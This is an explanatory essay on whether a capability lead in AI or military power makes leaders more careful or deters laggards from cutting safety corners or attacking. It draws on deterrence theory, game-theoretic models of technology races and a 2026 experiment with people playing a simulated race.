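# Whether a capability lead deters rivals from cutting safety corners or attacking

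## What is a lead supposed to prevent?

A capability lead is the margin by which one actor's technology or military power exceeds its nearest rival's. The actor in front is the leader, and the one behind is the laggard. Statesmen, military planners and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have argued that a large lead makes the world safer because the leader can be cautious without falling behind, and its rivals see no point in racing recklessly or attacking. The argument is older than AI, and governments have used it to justify fleets, missiles and laboratories.

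In AI, the argument usually concerns the United States and China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made it in a ChinaTalk interview with Jordan Schneider soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. If the United States were two years ahead, Amodei said, it might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use the technology to dominate them, and he saw no options in that position. He also acknowledged that trying to build such a lead might be futile.

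Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that close competition would push firms in both countries to release models without prudent testing, and that talks with China about safety go best when the American advantage is large. In a scenario set in 2028, it calls an overwhelming American advantage in AI "a powerful deterrent to aggression", but it gives that claim one sentence and doesn't say who would otherwise attack or how. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese firms whose access to chips it wants governments to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in what the paper recommends. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues more modestly that a longer American lead would allow more time to manage risks and add leverage in negotiations.

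### Four claims in one

These writers are making several predictions at once, about different people. Pulled apart, the popular argument contains four:

- A lead lets the leader be careful.
- A lead makes the laggard give up rather than gamble.
- A lead stops rivals from attacking.
- The leader will notice if any of this stops being true.

Any one of them can be false while the others hold. For example, a lead may not make a company more careful. A company two years ahead has time to test its systems for six months, but nothing obliges it to, and it could use those months to get further ahead. It also has to feel ahead. In 2026, when Amodei and others were calling for pacing (deliberately running frontier AI development below its maximum speed), the researcher Zilan Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* about asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough.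 Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian inferred from the policies on offer that the working answer was "the larger, the better". A leader who thinks that way will never consider its lead large enough to give some of it up for safety.

A laboratory that trails its competitor by a year may decide that the race is lost and turn to other products. It may also reason that careful work guarantees second place, and skip its safety tests for a small chance of first. Skipping tests for this reason is a form of cutting safety corners, which means accepting a higher chance of accident or loss of control in order to develop or deploy sooner. Whether to attack is a separate decision. A state can drop out of the race and then sabotage the leader's data centres, or it can race recklessly for years without attacking anyone.

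People seldom state the claim that a leader would notice what its rivals are doing, but in practice the rest of the argument depends on it. A leader that pauses for six months to do safety work is betting that it knows how far behind the laggard is, and one that relies on deterrence is betting that it would notice a rival losing patience.

### The basic terms

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect failure or retaliation. In deterrence by denial, the rival expects to fail. For example, an army that fortifies the only pass through a mountain range leaves an invader little hope of getting across. In deterrence by punishment, the rival expects retaliation. A state that cannot hold its border may still prevent an invasion if it can ruin the invader's cities afterwards. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) points out that the power to deny matters before a war as well as during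 it, because a possible attacker takes it into account when deciding whether to attack.

Some classic theorists thought denial was more persuasive than the threat of punishment. A rival can see the troops in the pass, but its estimate of punishment depends largely on what it thinks the defender intends. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the US Army, traces this reasoning to Glenn Snyder in 1959.

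Dissuasion, in the sense relevant to leads, means being so far ahead that a rival decides not to compete at all. For example, a country that could afford an aircraft carrier may never build one if its neighbour already has ten. US defence planners adopted this aim in the early 2000s. Mazarr and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any mix of threats, deployments and assurances that keeps a state from aggression.

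A preventive attack is one made now because the attacker expects its position to worsen. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, years before Iraq could have had a weapon.

Strategic surprise is an attack or advance that finds its victim unprepared and changes the course of a conflict or competition, as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor did in December 1941. An intelligence failure is a failure to collect, interpret, pass on or act on information that would have given warning. In the autumn of 1973, for example, Israeli military intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing but judged war unlikely until almost the last day. Surprise and intelligence failure often occur together, but either can occur alone. A rival may hide its preparations so well that even a competent service would miss them, or an agency may badly misread a rival that then doesn't attack.

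### Why capability alone does not deter

A large arsenal or a superior AI model deters nobody by itself. The rival must know of it, must believe that the leader will use it, and must prefer the status quo to acting. A simple inequality keeps these conditions apart. Suppose that a rival attacks when

$$pG - (1-p)L - rC > S$$

where $p$ is the chance of success as the rival sees it, $G$ is what it would gain by succeeding and $L$ what it would lose by failing. The rival puts the chance of retaliation at $r$ and its cost at $C$. $S$ is the value it places on not attacking and living with what follows. Denial lowers $p$, and punishment raises $r$ or $C$. All of these are the rival's own estimates, so a capability that leaves them unchanged has no deterrent effect, however formidable it is. Neither kind of threat does anything to raise $S$.

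It is easy to let a rival know about a garrison, but harder to let it know about an AI lead, because the leader has good reason to hide its best models and methods from imitators. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a scenario in which the Americans are behind. In it, China's released models seem about six months ahead, but the true margin is unclear. A government in that position could easily underestimate the lead, and then the lead would not deter it. It could also overestimate the lead and panic.

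A rival may believe that the leader is stronger yet doubt its will. James Wirtz, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, writes in per Concordiam's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* that once deterrence fails, the conflict becomes a test of who will endure a long fight to reverse the new situation, and the challenger has bet that the defender will not. A stronger state can lose that test if it cares less about the outcome. Mazarr and colleagues note that few governments doubt a country will fight for its own territory, but many have convinced themselves that it would abandon a distant ally.

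$p$ can also remain high for one particular plan of attack even when the defender is stronger overall. Mazarr and colleagues cite John Mearsheimer's argument that deterrence is likely to fail when an attacker has a quick, decisive strategy and will often hold when the attacker faces a war of attrition. An attacker who believes a quick plan will work may not care who would win a long war.

*What Deters and Why* finds that the remaining condition, that the rival prefer the status quo, matters most. The study covers 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect other countries from attack, and it examines four episodes closely: the Nordic countries and West Berlin in the Cold War, Kuwait in 1990 and Georgia in 2008. It concludes that weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter and that some intensely motivated ones cannot be deterred. When Soviet leaders considered invading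 Afghanistan in 1979, they played down the risks because they were preoccupied with the risks of losing a client state. In the inequality, $S$ had fallen so low that a poor gamble looked acceptable.

For that study's close case studies, the researchers chose situations in which the local balance of forces ran against the United States. They left out cases of large American superiority, though they granted that such superiority can help. Their ranking of motive above capability may therefore not fully apply to a leader with an overwhelming margin. They also could not identify any failure in which the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intent.

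The same research gives reasons to doubt that a leader would notice deterrence failing. A rival that has not attacked may never have wanted to, or may be waiting for a better moment, and the two look alike from outside. Mazarr and colleagues distinguish general deterrence, the ongoing effort to keep rivals from considering an attack, from immediate deterrence, which means stopping a specific, imminent attack. General deterrence can fail without the defender realising it. Decisions for war also tend to form over months or years, and participants often cannot say afterwards when they made up their minds, so there may be no single order or meeting for an intelligence service to discover.

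### Three ways to measure a lead

The size of a lead depends on what one measures. A lead in time is how long the laggard needs to reach the leader's current level. A lead in performance is the gap between what the two can do today. A lead in resources is the gap between what they can commit in money, people, factories and, in AI, compute (the specialised chips that train and run the models).

Suppose Country A owns a million advanced chips and Country B a hundred thousand. A's best model scores 80 per cent on a test of scientific problem-solving, and B's, released today, scores 79. A's models first reached 79 per cent a year ago.

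| Measure | Country A | Country B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 1,000,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Tenfold |
| Time | Reached 79% a year ago | Reached 79% today | 12 months |
| Performance | 80% | 79% | 1 point |

A is far ahead in resources but almost level in performance. Suppose progress then speeds up, so that both countries gain four points a month on a harder test, with B three months behind. A's lead in time has shrunk from twelve months to three, but its lead in performance has grown to twelve points. A shorter lead can therefore matter more when progress is faster.

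Estimates of the American lead over China differ in much the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and converts it into a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation of models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, and thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not fast-follow, that is, catch up with less effort by learning from the leader's products, methods or secrets. The longer figure falls within Astral Codex Ten's range, so copying may account for much of the difference between the lead that American chips should produce and the actual lead.

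China is ahead of the United States on some measures. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites figures from *Fortune* in which the United States holds 74 per cent of the world's compute, but Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of the previous year's downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than American models did. Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster across its economy and security services.

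The claims depend on different kinds of lead. A leader that wants to pause for six months needs a lead in time. Dissuasion seems to require a lead in resources, since a rival with as many chips and as much money has little reason to think the gap is permanent. Denial requires a lead in performance at a particular task, such as finding and repairing software flaws before an intruder can use them. Evidence that the United States has ten times as much compute as a rival is therefore not enough to show that it could repel an attack or pause without losing its lead.

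A leader that delays new models may also lose less of its lead than the length of the delay. Amodei's example subtracts six months from a two-year lead and leaves eighteen months, which assumes that the laggard advances at the same speed whatever the leader does. ChinaTalk questions that assumption. If American laboratories held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might change little.

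### How a lead can frighten the rival

The inequality shows how a growing lead could make an attack both less promising and more likely. Suppose a rival expects to gain 100 if an attack succeeds and lose 50 if it fails, with an even chance of losing another 60 to retaliation. With a 30 per cent chance of success, attacking is worth 30 − 35 − 30 = −35. If the rival values the status quo at zero, it does not attack. Now suppose the leader pulls further ahead and the chance of success drops to 20 per cent. Denial has improved, because attacking is now worth 20 − 40 − 30 = −50. But if the rival also concludes that the leader will soon be able to dictate terms, it may value a future without an attack at −80. It would then prefer to attack, even though attacking is worth less than before. These numbers are invented, and the result depends entirely on how far the rival's view of its future falls.

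Some historical evidence supports taking that fall seriously. Mazarr and colleagues found that opportunism was a less common source of aggression than desperation over real or perceived threats to security or status. They also cite Richard Ned Lebow, who counted fear of an imminent shift for the worse among the motives that deterrence handles badly. Amodei worried that China might dominate the United States if the two were level. A planner in Beijing can have the same worry about the United States, with better grounds because China is behind. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* read Amodei's call for pacing as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". A state newspaper is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately fear, but it shows that the reassuring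 interpretation is not the only one in circulation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow China's AI companies risk setting off a conflict between the two countries.

The claims also conflict in more ordinary ways. Time spent on caution may shorten the lead that is meant to deter and dissuade, which is why Amodei, in the essay that Qian quotes, treats the size of the lead as the limit on how far democracies can slow down. A leader that displays its best systems to deter rivals also gives imitators something to study. Dissuasion requires convincing the laggard that it cannot catch up, but deterrence requires that the laggard still find its position bearable. Mazarr and colleagues warn that leaving an adversary no way out is a poor way to sustain deterrence, and they recommend easing its security fears alongside the threats. A leader could offer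 the laggard a share of the benefits or limits on how it will use its advantage, but it would have to persuade the laggard that these promises will still bind once the leader is strong enough to break them.

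## What do models of technology races say about leads and safety?

Two of the four claims concern how rivals respond to incentives: that a lead lets the leader be careful, and that it makes the laggard give up. Game theorists have modeled both mathematically. In each model, taking precautions slows a competitor down, and moving faster raises its chance of finishing first. The models differ on whether a wider gap makes disaster less likely. They contain no data on real laboratories, so they are mainly useful for showing which assumptions each claim requires.

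### When only the winner can cause a disaster

In the simplest model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins and deploys its AI, which avoids disaster with probability $s$.

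A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the laggard can win only by choosing safety below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth just under $s - \Delta$ to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI works safely. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. So the laggard stays behind as long as

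$$(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, and safety cannot exceed 1, so it chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. Some examples:

| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
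| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the first row, the laggard gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would get it no more than letting the leader win. If the leader took any more precautions, the laggard would cut its own safety enough to win.

In this model, as in the popular argument, a larger lead makes the leader safer, but only until the gap equals the level of enmity. At that point the leader is already taking every precaution. Enmity also matters as much as the gap. If a government doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 by means that also double enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to firms that promise to share extreme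 profits. A firm entitled to part of its rival's winnings has less to lose from coming second, which amounts to lower enmity.

A gap of 1 here equals everything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If complete safety would take two years of extra work, a one-year lead is a gap of 0.5, but if it would take ten years, the same lead is a gap of 0.1. How safe a leader can be without falling behind therefore depends on how long safety takes as well as on the size of its lead.

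*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises this model and also gives the laggard's choice of safety, which is $1 - e$ times the leader's, where $e$ is enmity. When enmity is 1, the laggard takes no precautions. The laggard never causes an accident in the original model, because it always loses and so never deploys anything.

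### When the laggard can deploy too

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, drop that assumption. Their model has two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage, and either can deploy a risky technology at any time. The authors labelled the 2022 draft preliminary, so its exact thresholds may change, but the main finding also appears in the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The game runs as follows:

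1. Each state has a level of technical knowledge: 1, 2 or 3. The leader starts at 2 and the laggard at 1.
2. In each period both states see both levels. They then choose, at the same moment, whether to wait or deploy, and how powerful a version to deploy. A state cannot deploy a version above its own level.
3. A more powerful version is more likely to win. However, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs a higher risk of disaster than one that deploys a version one step below.
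4. The state with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster. If it does neither, the other state gets its chance. Equal versions have an even chance of going first.
5. If nobody has won and no disaster has happened, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and the game repeats.

At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can neither fail nor cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets $-e$, and a disaster gives both states −1. Each payoff is one less than in the older model, so enmity means the same thing in both.

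A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why it might gamble. Suppose that it is certain to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth $-e$. If it deploys its crude version now, it wins with probability $w$ and causes a disaster with probability $d$. Otherwise nothing happens and it loses later. Deploying is therefore worth $-d - (1-w-d)e$, which beats waiting when

$$e(w + d) > d.$$

With a 10 per cent risk of disaster, three laggards would choose as follows:

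| Laggard | Chance of winning | Enmity | Value of waiting | Value of deploying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and hostile | 30% | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.40 | Deploy |
| Capable, less hostile | 30% | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.22 | Wait |
| Far behind, hostile | 5% | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.525 | Wait |

In the full game, the laggard might catch up and the leader might cause a disaster of its own, so the threshold is different. It still depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's crude version ends the race, whatever the outcome.

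A laggard that is far behind gives up, as the popular argument predicts. A capable, hostile laggard doesn't, and the shared risk can fall if it catches up. It will probably still deploy, but with more knowledge it can build an equally powerful version with, say, a 2 per cent risk of disaster instead of 10. When enmity is moderate, catching up raises the shared risk, because the laggard had been waiting and now becomes willing to deploy. That makes two states willing to deploy instead of at most one.

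A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful. If the leader expects the laggard to deploy something dangerous, the leader has a reason to deploy first and end the race before the laggard causes an accident. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the motive for preventive attack. This incentive is a problem for the first claim because the leader takes more risk despite being ahead.

Some of this depends on the game's design. The game has only three levels of knowledge, so it cannot compare a one-month lead with a six-month lead. A state's chance of success with a given version also does not depend on how far ahead its rival is, which makes gambling look better for the state that is behind than it would if the leader could defend itself. Where the game has several possible equilibria, the paper reports the one with the least risk, so real rivals might do worse.

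Taken at face value, the model implies that outsiders could make a hostile race safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model as a guide to doing either, and suggest that lowering enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the minimum risk.

### Risk compensation

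Safety research may not help at every size of gap between competitors, because people take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster and lose some of the protection they provide.

In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and the laggard starts one level behind. Suppose researchers reduce the risk of disaster from deploying the most powerful version of the technology from 21 per cent to 16. At 21 per cent, neither state deploys while one is ahead, and if they draw level, both choose the less powerful, safer version. At 16 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage of the race. Each deployment is safer than it would have been, but there are more of them, and the overall chance of disaster rises.

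Further improvement does reduce the danger once both states are deploying everything they have, because they cannot respond by deploying more. Safety research is therefore more likely to help between bitter rivals, who would deploy anyway, than between mild ones who were holding back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists might sometimes delay sharing a partial safety improvement until they can make the technology much safer, or might instead work on a less dangerous substitute. This advice assumes that scientists can tell which kind of rivalry they face. If they guess wrong, they would be withholding research that could prevent an accident.

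### Would a leader spend its lead?

Amodei proposed that a leader should use some of its lead to work on safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when a self-interested firm would do so. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1, and can change speed at any time. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate $g$, which is slower than the firms' maximum speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays within what society can handle safely. Once it goes further, it puts both firms at risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

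A firm's profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at a rate $\beta$ with its rival's, where $\alpha$ is the larger. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. If the hazard is the same everywhere beyond the limit, there are two thresholds:

- If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe limit, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. When the hazard is lower than this, racing is worth the risk to both, and they will not pace permanently.
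- A firm that holds back while its rival races gives up growth of $(1-g)\alpha$. When the hazard is higher than this, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival won't.

Between the thresholds, the result depends on what the leader expects the laggard to do. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader slightly ahead. If the laggard will join in pacing once it has caught up, the leader slows down and both stay safe from then on. If the laggard will keep racing, the leader races too, because racing from the start earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5 per cent more than the 0.3396 it would earn by slowing down and then resuming.

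In the cautious outcome of this model, the leader slows down until the laggard draws level, and then both pace themselves. The leader Amodei describes, by contrast, would still be ahead after its pause. Slowing down is worthwhile in the model because of the safe period after the lead has gone. If capabilities are already far beyond what society can handle, the leader doesn't slow down, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

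In the model, two kinds of safety progress also have opposite effects. Research that makes a given overreach less dangerous favours racing, much as in risk compensation. Faster growth in the safe limit favours pacing, because firms that stay within the limit can still grow quickly. This gives a leader some reason to pay for safety research, although even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

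A leader could also trade technology for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. No outside power enforces the pact, so both sides must have an interest in keeping it. When supremacy is very valuable, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them falls in a middle range. A likely reason is that a leader barely ahead has little to offer and risks being overtaken, while a leader far ahead has little to fear and so little reason to share.

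### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

The leader in the first model can choose the right safety level only because it knows the gap. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the right level is 0.4. A leader that wrongly thinks the gap is 0.1 will choose 0.2, cutting corners unnecessarily. A leader that thinks the gap is 0.4 will choose 0.8, and a laggard that knows the true gap can then win with safety just under 0.6. The world is safer in that case than if the leader had known the gap, because the winner's safety is nearly 0.6 instead of 0.4.

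Armstrong and colleagues find something similar when they average over many possible races. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
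|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. The other two rows swap order between the columns because their dangers arise in different situations. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When positions are public, the danger comes from close races, however strong the teams are.

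These figures assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety, then state $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-m(k_i-k_j)\right)}.$$

The parameter $m$ measures the decisiveness of the race. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when $m$ is 1, 77 per cent when $m$ is 6 and 98 per cent when $m$ is 20. Decisiveness is low when researchers don't yet know which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear.

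Public knowledge of positions is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness ($m$) rises above about 6. When luck plays a large part in the race, two states that know they are close gain little by cutting corners, so they don't. In a highly decisive race, any small advantage wins, so the same knowledge makes them drop their precautions. If AI development becomes more predictable as it nears its goal, openness about who is ahead could help early on but become dangerous later.

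Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, hoping the Americans would think themselves hopelessly behind. American officials could not check the claim, and they responded by building faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, was a demonstration that anyone could verify, and it made the Americans speed up too. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this response to the small gap in satellites, since the United States launched its own four months later. But that gap is much easier to judge in hindsight than it was at the time, so the case is a weak test of the theory. Building up missiles is also different from cutting safety corners.

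Hidden progress is a clearer problem for firms trying to pace together. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose each firm can see its rival's capabilities only after a delay of $L$, when the rival deploys. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of $(1-g)L$ before anyone can respond. With $g = 0.5$, a six-month delay gives it a lead equivalent to three months' work at full speed. In the middle range of hazards, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

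Fudenberg and Koh's other model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is bleaker because a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, neither will race forever. If news of a stop travels slowly, then in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the firms trust each other's rationality too little, this happens in every equilibrium.

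In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other, and the race is safest when they don't know who is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep observing and responding to each other, and this visibility makes restraint possible. The second model is more realistic for AI companies, which release systems repeatedly and can respond to one another, but only if they learn of a rival's progress early enough.

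### More rivals, and a disaster nobody can avoid

Having fewer competitors, like having a lead, can reduce competitive pressure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the effect of the number of competitors. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed, and the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe rises.

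When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race to build AGI even though each expects building it to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris account (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it may also make AGI safer, because firms can afford to spend more on precautions.

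The paper's highlighted results cover changes in the number of firms and in each firm's resources. Merging two laboratories removes a competitor, while restricting a laggard's chips only weakens one. These results don't directly address the distance between first and second place, so they are not evidence that a wide lead is safe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about races in which almost all of the reward goes to the winner. It describes a "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. If a firm believes that its rival will deploy regardless, it faces the shared disaster either way, so even a very large disaster does not restrain it as the prospect of nuclear war is supposed to. Only the prize for being first affects its decision. The paper proposes making the firm that deploys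 liable for the harm, so that some of the cost would depend on its decision to deploy.

### Where the disagreements come from

Much of the disagreement about leads comes from different assumptions about who can deploy a dangerous system. In Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winner can, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* only the most advanced firm's capabilities create risk. The leader in both models therefore controls the danger for as long as its lead lasts. In Stafford and colleagues' game, the laggard can cause the disaster by itself, so a lead does not give the leader that control.

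Emery-Xu and colleagues tested the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter by letting the loser's count too. Each side then took less care, because part of the benefit of its precautions went to its rival. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and no state knows its own capability, each side's safety under the formula falls to 55 per cent of its level in the winner-only game, unless that level was already at its maximum.

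The laggard's gamble does not depend much on who bears the disaster. Stafford and colleagues also solved a version of their game in which an accident harms only the state that deployed. Their main results held, because a desperate laggard dreads losing enough to risk harming itself. The leader, however, no longer had a reason to deploy early to prevent its rival's accident. A shared disaster can make the leader either more restrained or more reckless. It gives the leader a reason to hold back if pausing removes the danger, as it does when nobody else can build anything as dangerous, but not if someone else will deploy anyway.

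AI does not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Laggards do release models, and DeepSeek did not need to be ahead of the American laboratories to release R1. If only the world's most capable system could cause a catastrophe, such releases could not cause one, and a long lead would give the leader time to be careful. If a hurried, second-best system could cause one, the leader's caution would not be enough, and safety would depend on how badly the laggard wanted to win. Which case applies may depend on the kind of disaster. A laggard's model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon long before it could escape human control.

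Which of these models applies also depends on whether the competitors know their positions. A laggard can give up because it is hopelessly behind only if it knows that it is. The models also assume that a laggard that knows its position will weigh the odds correctly. A 2026 experiment tested this assumption with people in a simulated race.

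## Do people and states that fall behind give up or take more risks?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company racing a competitor for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's earlier choices and positions. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds.

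The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Every round also paid a small amount, and Unsafe paid 1.4 points more than Safe whatever the rival did. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine, with a 60 per cent maximum, had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

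These rules give both players a reason to edge ahead. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright and could expect about 99 points. If both chose Unsafe every time, each could expect about 7. With a 10 per cent maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe, so that group had little reason to choose Safe.

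### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but after the first round players chose it 56.4 per cent of the time at 90 per cent and 55.8 per cent of the time at 60. They also predicted that a person's taste for gambling, measured by a choice among six lotteries, would be related to their choices in the race, but they found no relationship.

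The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often, 64.0 per cent of the time. The lower risk may not explain this, because 69 per cent of this group were South African, against 23 per cent of the group at 60 per cent, and the difference is no longer significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other personal characteristics.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which the researchers had not committed to in advance. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players were less likely to choose Unsafe the more steps they were ahead (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). The result is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice.

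The effect also reverses after a player's own Unsafe move. The table applies the paper's coefficients to a player who would be equally likely to choose either option when level with the rival.

| Previous round | Coefficient per step ahead | Chance of Unsafe, one step behind | Chance of Unsafe, one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 57% | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 52% | 48% |
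| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 46% | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 45% | 55% |

Only the top row clearly supports the title. When the analysis gives position a single effect, regardless of what happened in the previous round, that effect is slightly positive, so players who were ahead took a little more risk, if anything. One probable reason is that the only way to get ahead in this game is to choose Unsafe more often than the other player. Cautious players therefore fall behind, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being behind from the effect of being cautious.

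The rival's last move is a better predictor than position. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time if the rival had just done so (p = 0.002), and this result holds in every version of the main analysis. But neither the rival's move (p = 0.057) nor position (p = 0.064) is significant in the statistical model registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking.

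Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who used four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The simulation reproduced the broad differences between the three groups. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the differences could arise because players copy their rivals, even if no one fears falling behind.

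The experiment's rules also make it impossible to tell whether players who fell behind were gambling or giving up. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure of losing risked nothing by choosing Unsafe and earned 1.4 points more per round. A player who had given up would therefore make the same choice as one who was gambling on a comeback.

The experiment shows that many people will accept a large personal risk to get ahead of a competitor, and it suggests that they tend to match a competitor who cuts corners. It is much weaker evidence about states or laboratories, because the players were individuals competing for £2, with no colleagues, regulators or voters to answer to. Their accidents also hurt nobody else, whereas the most worrying laggard in the models endangers everyone. The researchers caution that their results are associations and do not show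 what causes what.

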